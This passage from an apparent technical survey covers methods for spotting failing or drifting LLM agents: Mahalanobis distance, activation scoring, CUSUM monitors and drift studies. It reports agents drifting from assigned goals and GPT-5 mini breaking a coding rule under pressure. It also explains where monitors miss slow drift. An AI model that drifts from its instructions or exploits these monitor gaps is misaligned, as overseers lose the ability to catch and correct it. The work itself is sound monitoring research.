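The code rejects the output if the score is above 2. The minimum of a set of numbers can never exceed their mean, so the score is never positive and the check never rejects anything. With two examples, the score is always −1 unless the distances are equal. Distances of 0.8 and 1.0, for instance, have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the minimum is one standard deviation below the mean. The page nevertheless shows a z-score of 3.847 and the verdict "REJECT", although the code as written would return "PASS".

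The formula mistakenly takes the mean and standard deviation from the new output's distances to the examples, instead of from the good outputs' own distances to their centre. Even with the formula corrected, there would be too little data, because two vectors of equal length are equally far from their centre, so the standard deviation would be zero.

The entropy check has a different error. It sums $-p\ln p$ over the token chosen at each position, instead of over all the possible tokens at a single position. A token chosen with a probability of 0.01 is a sign of great uncertainty, but it adds only 0.046 to the total. Ten such tokens add 0.46, which is below the limit of 3.5, so they pass. A confidently chosen token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.095, so an answer of 37 such tokens reaches 3.51 and fails.

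The check therefore responds mostly to length. One token can contribute at most 0.368, at a probability of about 0.37, so no answer of nine tokens or fewer can reach the limit. Testing the function on one known good output and one known bad output would have exposed the faulty z-score, and testing it on answers of different lengths would have exposed the entropy error.

### Mahalanobis distance

Cosine distance from a centre ignores the shape of the reference set. Good outputs may vary widely in some respects and hardly at all in others, and some of their features may vary together. Successful runs with more steps, for example, usually also have more tool calls. Mahalanobis distance takes both facts into account:

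$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For example, two features, steps and tool calls, might have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose one run is two standard deviations above the mean on both features, and another is two above on steps but two below on tool calls. Measured in standard deviations, both runs are at an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94, because runs with many steps and few tool calls almost never occur in the reference set.

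Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. Activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer reference vectors than dimensions, the matrix cannot be inverted without some correction. A common simplification keeps only the standard deviation of each dimension and ignores the correlations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "diagonal Mahalanobis distance". According to the paper, dividing by the standard deviation helps because misbehaviour shows most clearly in dimensions that barely vary on clean inputs. A shift of 0.2 counts as two standard deviations in a dimension that normally varies by 0.1, but only a fifth of one in a dimension that normally varies by 1. Because this method ignores correlations, it cannot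 distinguish the two runs in the example above, which would again have the same distance of 2.83.

Feng and colleagues added a weighted full Mahalanobis distance to their guard model's score, measured from a reference fitted to activations on safe conversations. The overall average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 44.8%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, it rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. The largest gain was on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, where detection rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. For false claims about tool calls, the failure most like an agent's silent failure, detection rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%.

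The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili examples to the reference set, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6% with no loss of detection. Unfamiliar but harmless outputs are a serious source of false alarms, although a developer who notices a new kind of output can correct the reference set by adding a few examples.

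Mahalanobis distance did much worse in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), which compared 46 scores on answers from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Averaged over the three models, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.50 on the four tasks, while token count had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.70. On most tasks, then, hallucinated answers tended to be closer to the reference than correct ones.

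The reference may explain much of this. Agnimo and colleagues fitted it to 1,000 training examples per task and describe no step that removed wrong answers. In the answers they evaluated, 57% to 96% counted as errors, depending on the model and the task. If the training answers had similar error rates, the centre of the reference was largely set by wrong answers, and correct answers would often look unusual. Their own explanation is that a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one and need not look atypical. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows the risk of building a reference from a weak model's unfiltered answers.

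### Comparing an answer with its own prompt

Some methods avoid collecting good outputs by using the prompt as the reference. They suit tasks in which a model answers from supplied documents, since a faithful answer should stay close to them. Each token of the prompt and the answer has a hidden state, the vector of activations at that token. A two-sample test checks whether the prompt's vectors and the answer's vectors could have come from the same distribution. In *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) use a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and treat a larger distance between the two sets of vectors as a sign of hallucination.

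Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, replace that distance with a count. They put the $n_1$ prompt tokens and $n_2$ answer tokens into one pool of *n* vectors and find the *k* nearest neighbours of each prompt token. The statistic *T* is the number of those neighbours that are also prompt tokens. If the two sets have the same distribution, its expected value is

$$E[T]=k\,\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

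With six prompt tokens, four answer tokens and *k* equal to 1, the expected number of prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour is another prompt token is 30/9, or about 3.3. If the answer's vectors sit in a separate cluster, the count is 6. A count well above the expected value means the answer has moved away from the prompt. Counting only from the prompt's side treats the prompt as a fixed reference, whereas the older symmetric test also counts neighbours from the answer's side.

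The table gives the AUROC for hallucination detection on three collections. MS MARCO contains long answers to search questions, the CNN/DM and Recent News collection contains summaries, and CoQA contains conversational answers.

| Model | Test | MS MARCO | CNN/DM and Recent News | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ASK-NN | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | Symmetric test | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
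| Mistral-7B | MMD | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | ASK-NN | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | Symmetric test | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | MMD | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

ASK-NN and the symmetric test differ by at most 0.03, which is within the reported uncertainty, so the one-sided count adds little here. Performance depends much more on the task. Detection on summaries is close to chance with Llama-2-7B, perhaps because a good summary also differs from its source in wording and density.

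The test's formulas assume that tokens are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text are not. When Zakharov and colleagues used the test to tell human-written abstracts from GPT-4's, its false-alarm rate could stray from the intended level even though each vector represented a whole text. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the count brought the rate back close to that level. This problem matters less for ranking answers, as in the table, than for setting an alarm.

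### Scoring a run by its most unusual step

Naagarajan and Streif apply the idea to whole agent runs. They record the activations in the agent's final layer at the last token before each action, when the agent has read everything so far but has not yet written its next move. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a vector $h_t$ of 4,096 numbers at each step *t*. The reference consists of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every dimension, taken over all the steps of successful runs. The score of a new step is

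$$z_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left\|\frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right\|_2$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions. This is diagonal Mahalanobis distance divided by $\sqrt d$, which makes it a kind of average z-score. If a vector had three dimensions with z-scores of 1, −2 and 2, its score would be $\sqrt{(1+4+4)/3}$, or 1.73. An ordinary step scores about 1.

The run's score is the highest $z_t$ among its steps, because one bad step can ruin an otherwise normal run and an average would hide it. Each step has a score as soon as the agent reaches it, so the same calculation could in principle raise an alarm during the run.

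The full detector adds two more signals. One records whether any tool call returned an error. The other embeds the agent's messages and measures their cosine distance from the centre of successful runs. The detector standardises each signal *s* on the successful runs and adds the results with equal weight:

$$D=\sum_s\frac{s-\bar s}{\hat\sigma_s}$$

For example, a run might be 2.0 standard deviations above the average for successful runs on activations, 1.7 above on tool errors and 0.5 below on text, for a total score of 3.2. The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the successful runs' totals, and no step uses labelled failures.

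Failure labels helped very little in the one direct comparison. On an early collection of 165 runs, weights tuned with these labels gave an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.859 for equal weights. A classifier trained directly on the activations reached 0.793, below the simple distance at 0.842. However, the collection had only 21 successes, too few to train a classifier on 4,096 dimensions.

Those figures for the distance and the equal-weight sum are too high, because the successful runs helped set the reference against which the detector scored them. When Naagarajan and Streif removed each successful run from the reference before scoring it, the AUROC for activations fell from 0.842 to 0.781. The sum of the three signals scored 0.813 under this stricter method, and they give that as the figure to expect in use.

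### How well the distance finds failed runs

The main test used 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with Qwen2.5-32B simulating the customer. Only 64 runs succeeded, so the reference set was small and came from a weak agent. The usual argument for a reference set depends on the opposite balance, with many good runs and few failures. However, the detector may not need many more successful runs. In the earlier collection, its AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with 5 to 21 successful runs in the reference set.

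The table gives the AUROC of each signal. The model judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the run had failed.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 | – | – |
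| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations rank failures better than transcript length or text embeddings do, and both differences are statistically significant. Their advantage over step count is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for step count) and the paper reports no direct test between the two. They perform almost equally on airline tasks, so most of the evidence favoring activations comes from retail tasks, which contributed only 18 of the 64 successes.

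Taking the highest step score gives long runs more chances to look unusual, just as taking the maximum entropy does for long answers. To check this, Naagarajan and Streif predicted each run's score from transcript length and ranked the runs by the part of the score that length did not predict. The AUROC for activations fell to 0.679, so length accounts for part of the result. This correction may remove too much, though, since some airline runs are long because the agent is failing. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so length cannot explain the AUROC of 0.794 there.

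The detectors based on repetition and tool sequences had little to detect because most of these failures are omissions, in which an agent stops early without looping or using its tools in an unusual order. Exact repetition of a tool call or a transition between tools appeared in only 27.2% of failed runs and 14.1% of successful ones.

The judge did worse than guessing and labeled 99% of runs as failures. Success on τ-bench depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end with the same transfer to a human as a failed one. The judge had access to neither the database nor a separate description of the task, so its score reflects this setup more than how well models can judge runs. The setup also affects the text embedding, whose performance depends heavily on which model plays the customer.

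### Failures with no tool error

Many of the failed runs contained a tool error, which a developer could find by searching the log. To estimate performance on silent failures, Naagarajan and Streif kept only runs without a tool error, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. Activations had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. The text embedding had an AUROC of 0.582, with an interval that included 0.5. For silent failures, 0.624 is a better guide than the headline 0.787.

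Activations and text catch partly different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number, #W0000000, that it had never looked up. The text of the request was close to that of successful runs, but the activations before the call were far from normal. The reverse happened when an agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human, because the wording was distinctive but a single step gave the activation score little to measure. Of the 144 failures in the earlier collection, both signals flagged 62, activations alone 18, text alone 28 and neither 36. The failures that only one signal flagged are the main argument for adding the two together.

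Activation scoring worked about as well when some of the reference runs were failures. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference, the AUROC for activations moved only from 0.842 to 0.849, while the AUROC for the text embedding fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so they hardly change the mean and standard deviation of the activations. The text method averages one vector per run, so its reference takes in the distinctive wording of each failure. The activation result helps developers who cannot verify every run. It also suggests that the activation score measures distance from typical steps more than distance from success, although no test went beyond 30% failed runs.

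### Wrong answers in arithmetic and finance

Because other models rarely succeeded on τ-bench, Naagarajan and Streif compared model families on easier tasks in which the agent had a calculator. The tasks were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and questions from FinQA that require calculations from financial reports. A failure on these tasks is a wrong final answer rather than an abandoned task.

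| Task | Agent | Successful runs | Activations | Text embedding | Transcript length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 of 100 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 852 of 1,319 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-Small-24B | 233 of 300 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B | 256 of 300 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| FinQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 58 of 191 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
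| FinQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 191 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FinQA | Mistral-Small-24B | 97 of 191 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Activations beat the text embedding in six of the seven tests, but they beat transcript length in only four and tied with it once. A large reference set of successes did not guarantee an advantage. Activations had their lowest score with Mistral-Small-24B on GSM8K, where the reference set had 233 successes, and one of their highest with the same model on FinQA, where it had 97.

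The rule for combining step scores also affects these numbers. Taking the maximum was best or tied for best in only three of 13 collections of runs. On GSM8K, averaging the three highest-scoring steps raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B from 0.81 to 0.85, probably because a wrong calculation disturbs several steps slightly instead of one step strongly. Naagarajan and Streif kept the maximum because they had chosen it before seeing the results.

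All the activation results require a model whose weights the developer can run. For an agent built on a commercial model, the sum *D* still works, but only with tool errors and text. Tool errors alone had an AUROC of 0.684 in the earlier collection, and they cannot reveal a failure that raises no error.

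## Detecting drift while the agent is working

Naagarajan and Streif score a run by its most unusual step, which works when one step is far from normal, but drift may never produce such a step. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift emerges gradually from individually plausible actions. An agent asked to compare three laptops might read a review, follow a link about batteries, look up how recyclers handle them, and finish with a summary of recycling law. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so a monitor needs some record of earlier steps to detect how far the run has drifted.

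### Adding up small deviations

The standard way to do this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let $z_t$ be the anomaly score of step *t*, standardised so that steps in good runs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose drift raises the mean to $\delta$ and the scores follow a normal distribution. The evidence that one step gives for drift is the logarithm of how much more probable its score is under drift:

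$$\ln\frac{f_\delta(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)}=\delta z_t-\frac{\delta^2}{2}=\delta\left(z_t-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

A score above $\delta/2$ is evidence for drift and a score below it is evidence against. Since nobody knows when the drift began, CUSUM adds up the evidence from whichever starting step gives the largest total. Writing *k* for $\delta/2$ and dropping the constant factor, that total is

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad S_0=0$$

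The zero keeps a long normal stretch from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

Suppose every step has a score of 1, *k* is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds 4. *S* grows by 0.5 per step, so it reaches 4 at step 8 and sets off the alarm at step 9, at 4.5. A rule that flags only individual steps scoring above 3 would never set off an alarm here.

Real scores are noisy, so the single-step rule would eventually detect the drift too. If the scores vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 44 steps on average, while CUSUM takes about 8. But CUSUM raises more false alarms at these settings, about one per 340 good steps compared with one per 740 for the single-step rule. Lowering the single-step threshold to 2.75 makes its false alarms as frequent as CUSUM's, but it still takes about 25 steps to detect the drift.

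The value of *k* limits how small a drift CUSUM can detect. If drift raises the average score by only 0.3, a *k* of 0.5 subtracts more than the drift adds, and the sum keeps falling back towards zero. A smaller *k* would catch this drift, but the threshold would then have to rise to prevent extra false alarms.

### A monitor for running agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies CUSUM to agents as they work. The basic monitor records 43 numbers at each step, in three channels. The first channel encodes the step's text as 32 numbers, using a simple hash of its three-character sequences, so the monitor needs no embedding model. The second has four summaries of token surprisal, which is $-\ln p$ for a chosen token to which the model gave probability $p$. The third has seven numbers for the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and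 any error.

For each channel, an echo-state network predicts the next step. This is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Its state $h_t$ mixes the previous state with the current step $x_t$, and a matrix *A* turns the result into a prediction:

$$h_t=(1-\alpha)h_{t-1}+\alpha\tanh(Wh_{t-1}+W_{\text{in}}x_t)$$

$$\hat x_{t+1}=A\,[h_t;\,x_t;\,1]$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly earlier steps fade from the state. Only *A* is fitted to data, using a single regression on healthy runs. Fitting took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a GRU, a common recurrent network in which training adjusts every connection.

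The monitor then measures how wrong the prediction was. Within each channel *c*, it divides every error by the usual error on healthy runs, squares it and takes the largest. It averages this over *K* random networks:

$$q_t^{(c)}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max_d\left(\frac{\hat x_{t,d,j}^{(c)}-x_{t,d}^{(c)}}{\sigma_d^{(c)}}\right)^2$$

The standardised value of $q_t^{(c)}$ goes into a CUSUM for that channel, and the monitor's score is the largest of the three sums.

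Accumulating each channel separately prevents a change in a small channel from being averaged out. Suppose a failure raises the four surprisal numbers by 3 standard deviations and leaves the other 39 numbers unchanged. The average rise across all 43 is only 0.28, too little to accumulate when *k* is 0.5. In simulated tests, separate accumulation mattered more than the choice of network. A GRU with the same channels and sums did better than the echo-state network, though it took longer to fit.

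Dubey sets the threshold by finding the highest score in each of a separate group of healthy runs and taking the 95th percentile of those scores. About 5% of healthy runs then trigger a false alarm. This per-run rate is more useful to an operator than a per-step rate, but it depends on new runs being about as long as those used to set the threshold, since every extra step is another chance to cross it.

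### Which failures it detects

The full collection contains 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from agents built on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey counts 770 of these runs as using real tools. In most of the tests, Dubey injected a failure at a known step, so the effects after that step can be measured. The table gives the range of detection rates across nine collections of real agent runs, not all of which contain every kind of failure.

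| Injected failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48–1.00 |
| Cascade of tool errors | 0.17–1.00 |
| Goal drift | 0.66–0.86 on four of five collections |
| Malformed tool result | 0.05–0.50 |
| Wrong document | 0.00–0.20 |

The monitor works best when a failure changes what the agent does. An agent that receives the wrong document may still read, summarise and answer as usual, so its steps remain predictable. Dubey added a channel of nine features that describe the tool results, such as whether a result is valid JSON (a common data format) and whether it resembles the query. Detection of corrupted content rose from 0.27 to 0.58, and detection of behavioural failures rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The extra channel did not improve detection when the corruption left the result's text unchanged. Naturally occurring failures were also much harder to detect than injected ones.

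Memory helps most when the agent keeps working long after the failure begins. Dubey compared the monitor with Mahalanobis distance, which scores each step separately, on 1,002 runs with injected failures. The monitor's detection rate was 0.09 higher when at most three steps followed the onset, 0.14 higher for four to eight steps and 0.40 higher for nine or more. On two collections of short research runs by the Qwen models, a version of Mahalanobis distance that uses the change between steps had a higher AUROC than the monitor, with 0.848 against 0.777 for the 7B model and 0.665 against 0.556 for the 3B model.

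Many failures end too soon for this advantage to matter. In AFTraj-2K, a collection from another project, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the onset, and only 53 continued for nine or more. The monitor detected 51% of those 53, compared with 17% for Mahalanobis distance. Across all the failures, it detected only 4.8% with a false-alarm budget of 5%, about as many as flagging one run in 20 at random would detect.

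Detection worked about as well without token surprisal. When Dubey removed that channel on four collections that include it, AUROC changed by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002. This helps developers whose provider withholds token probabilities, but it is weak evidence about detecting invented facts, because the injected failures mostly changed the agent's behaviour or its tool results.

An alarm during the run also gives the agent a chance to correct itself. In 25 live runs, Dubey had the agent retry after each behavioural alarm. Retrying fixed four of five goal drifts but none of the other failures. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the alarm still saved work because the system stopped it after 10 steps instead of 30.

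### Drift that is too slow to surprise

The goal drifts in the table were abrupt. Dubey reports that every monitor based on the surprise of individual steps missed slow goal drift. This included the monitor with CUSUM, even though detecting slow drift is the main reason to give a monitor memory.

The monitor can miss gradual drift because it accumulates prediction error, which can stay low as the agent moves away from its task. Suppose an agent's text moves away from the task by a cosine distance of 0.02 per step, while ordinary steps vary by 0.05. The network predicts each step from the ones just before it, so its error stays within the ordinary range even after 30 steps, when the text is 0.6 away from the task. CUSUM then has no excess error to add up. An extended version of the monitor does record each step's similarity to the task, but it also predicts that similarity from recent values.

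Measuring distance from a fixed point, the original request, should work better, because the score would keep rising as the agent moved away and CUSUM could accumulate those rising scores. But a good run may also move away from the wording of the request, for instance when an agent fixing a web page has to debug a database. Dubey found only a weak signal for slow drift, in a measure of how consistent the run remained with itself.

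Another language model can compare the latest steps directly with the task. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge caught all 21 injected goal drifts but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. It also flagged about 5% of healthy runs. The judge needs a model call for every check, while the monitor takes less than a millisecond per step. For long runs, it would make sense to use the judge for occasional checks against the task and the monitor for the steps in between.

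### How often agents drift

The value of a drift alarm also depends on how common drift is. The 2025 *Technical Report* by Arike and colleagues found drift in all four models they tested under pressure: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They score drift as the fall in the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When agents were simply told to maximise profits, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that profit was their only goal reduced drift significantly. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

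Menon and colleagues found that newer models resisted the same pressure almost completely unless they took over a run that had already drifted. One version of the takeover test included a scheduled change of goal. Most of the newer models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the old holdings. The instructions required them to use the whole budget, so not selling was drift by omission, and a monitor would have had no wrong purchase to flag.

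Coding agents can still drift far from their instructions when the pressure to break a rule appeals to values the model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks in a row and one rule to follow, while comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run. When the rule favoured security and the comments appealed to speed, GPT-5 mini drifted little.

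Developers may want some of these violations, such as refusing to write passwords into the code. The violations are also easy to detect without an anomaly score. In one experiment, obeying and violating the rule differed by a single setting, `anonymize`, which Saebo and colleagues checked with a text search. Changing that setting would probably barely affect an embedding of the whole step.

Current models seem to drift very little without deliberate pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from scratch, using around a thousand model calls per game. A language model then reviewed a sample of operations from each quarter of the run and judged whether they still served the task. The share that did was 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's lapses were violations of procedure, such as starting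 to code when told only to plan. Without those, its share was 99.3%.

The same runs show why an agent's first plan is a poor reference for detecting drift. On the largest games, only 91.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations in the last quarter followed its original plan, but all of them served the task. Nearly all of the unplanned work served the goal, and much of it was approved after the agent wrote the plan. A monitor that measured distance from the plan would have raised false alarms.

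These figures measure different things, and there is no standard measure for comparing them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers still lack a general criterion for goal drift and that the proposed measures are at an early stage. If drift is as rare in ordinary work as Bai and colleagues' results suggest, false alarms become the main practical problem. If 1% of runs drifted, and a monitor caught 80% of those but also flagged 5% of the good runs, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

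### Detectors that learn from whole runs

Three other papers cover detectors that look for faults in the sequence of steps as a whole. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) fits a small network to good plans. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on both good and faulty runs. The silent-failure study by Pathak and colleagues (November 2025) compares several standard methods, including support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a boundary around normal runs and flags anything outside it. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. For TrajAD, it is an average over the normal and anomalous classes.

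| Detector | Data for fitting | Synthetic anomalies | Real agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good plans | F1 of 0.92 | 86% and 92% of failures detected, false-alarm rate unknown |
| TrajAD | about 57,000 runs, half with planted errors | F1 of 0.82 | not tested |
| SVDD | normal runs of the same system | not tested | accuracy of 96% and 90%, labels partly set by rules |

Trajectory Guard combines two tests. One part of the network learns to place a task and its correct plan close together, which helps it recognise a sensible plan for the wrong task. The other compresses the sequence of steps into 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them, which works poorly when the order or content of the steps is strange. F1 on validation data was 0.92 with both parts, compared with 0.82 and 0.75 for the two parts separately. Standard anomaly detectors applied to the averaged embeddings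 of the steps scored 0.69 at best.

GPT-5 made the synthetic anomalies by inserting one to three inappropriate steps into good plans. In one example, an agent helping with a phone contract suddenly searches for new apps to download. Slow drift would be much less obvious. The two collections of real logs contain only failures, so a detector that flagged every run would score 100%, which makes the detection rates of 86% and 92% hard to interpret. Trajectory Guard's F1 also fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to compressing every plan into 128 numbers, regardless of its length.

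For TrajAD, Liu and colleagues took successful runs, planted an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest. The errors included faulty reasoning, needless loops and continuing after the task was finished. They trained Qwen3-4B to classify each run and identify the first bad step. Training raised its F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 and the share of cases in which it correctly identified the bad step from 5.5% to 53.8%. Identifying that step would help an agent go back to the right place and try again.

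When Liu and colleagues left tasks in simulated physical environments out of the training data, TrajAD still reached an F1 of 0.83 on them, against 0.71 for the untrained model. But the same procedure planted the errors in both the training and test data. Since a language model wrote everything after each error, TrajAD may have learned partly to recognise that model's style.

Pathak and colleagues used real runs from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Granite 3.1 8B and versions of Llama 3. The paper reports 4,275 runs for the first system and 894 for the second, although its counts of normal and anomalous runs for the first add up to 4,725. XGBoost, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs, was 98% accurate on the first system and 95% on the second. SVDD, which learns only from normal runs, was almost as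 accurate, at 96% and 90%.

The labels make the task easier than it sounds. A run counted as anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once, if its log contained an error, or if its path differed from one an expert had specified. The detectors' inputs include the total number of steps and the number of unique steps, which differ whenever a step is repeated. Under the first criterion, a legitimate second search would count as a failure, and errors that appear in the log are not silent failures.

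The detectors' mistakes are therefore more informative than their accuracy. On the stock-market test set, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies, and SVDD missed those 13 and three more. According to Pathak and colleagues, the misses were mostly short runs that had taken a wrong path without loops or errors, so their step counts and timings looked normal. Such runs are the closest to silent drift. All three studies also evaluate complete plans or runs, so they do not measure how soon after an error an alarm would sound.

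### Drift from an assigned role

An agent can keep working on its task while its manner changes. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ContextEcho*, using a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the session was unaffected. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner.

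For 17 of 23 models from ten organisations, the rating after the real session was at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. The change was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. CUSUM could still detect such an early shift, but only with a reference from fresh conversations, because one built from steps deep in ordinary sessions would make the changed manner look normal. The change did not always harm the work. When the models continued the same task, the real history improved their tool calls, probably because it contained useful information. In chats without tools, it led them to ignore formatting instructions.

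*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a less resource-intensive monitor for role drift that needs only text. It compares each message from the user with short descriptions of good conduct and of known mistakes, such as "I see systemctl active and assume deploy succeeded". The score is the average cosine similarity to the three closest good descriptions minus the average for the three closest bad ones. For example, averages of 0.45 and 0.50 give a score of −0.05, which is below the alarm threshold of −0.032.

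The wording of the descriptions mattered most. Abstract principles such as "simplicity over cleverness" gave an AUROC of 0.51 on 100 invented messages, and rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised it to 0.79. The final AUROC of 0.92 came after Wang added descriptions based on messages the detector had misclassified in the same test, so it overstates performance on new messages. Wang also reports 0.83 for messages from real sessions in the abstract, but writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come.

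A more basic problem is that the monitor scores what the user writes, not the agent's response, so at best it can recognise requests that tend to lead to mistakes. Wang also tested whether showing the alarm to the agent improved its behaviour, using six models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Overall, behaviour improved by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significant. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved by 0.07, but that result would not be significant after correcting for the four kinds of behaviour tested. Ding and colleagues' method is more direct because it tests what the model writes, but every check requires extra model calls.

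### Changes over weeks

Over weeks, the unit of comparison is a batch of outputs instead of a step. Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, have a model extract facts from news articles and arrange them in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. A program with fixed rules builds a second graph from the same articles. The anomaly score $A_t$ is a weighted sum of the differences between the two graphs, for example in how many of the available types of relation they use. The alarm threshold moves with past scores:

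$$\alpha_t=\mu_A(t)+\lambda\,\sigma_A(t)$$

If past scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and $\lambda$ is 2, the alarm sounds above 0.50.

A moving threshold can follow the drift it is supposed to detect. Suppose the score rises by the same amount every week and the history covers the last ten weeks. The new score is 5.5 weekly increases above the mean, but the rise has also pushed the standard deviation to about 2.9 increases, so the score is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With $\lambda$ at 2, the alarm never sounds, however far the score rises. Calculating the mean and standard deviation only from an initial period and adding a CUSUM would avoid this.

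Gupta and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about the alarm. It covers nine models, including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, at only three points in time, and the news source changed each time. The paper's text gives most hallucination rates as between 2% and 8%, but its results table has values from 28% to 95%.

A simpler approach is to test whether the provider has changed the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters have changed since an initial period. The developer collects reference outputs once and then repeats an inexpensive test. Possible causes include further training, new hidden instructions and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

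If the developer has only the text, they can compare features of old and new answers. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect a change in spread or shape even when the average stays the same. The test needs many answers to detect a small change. At the usual 5% significance level, the two samples' cumulative curves must differ by about 0.19 at some point if each sample has 100 answers, and by about 0.09 if each has 500.

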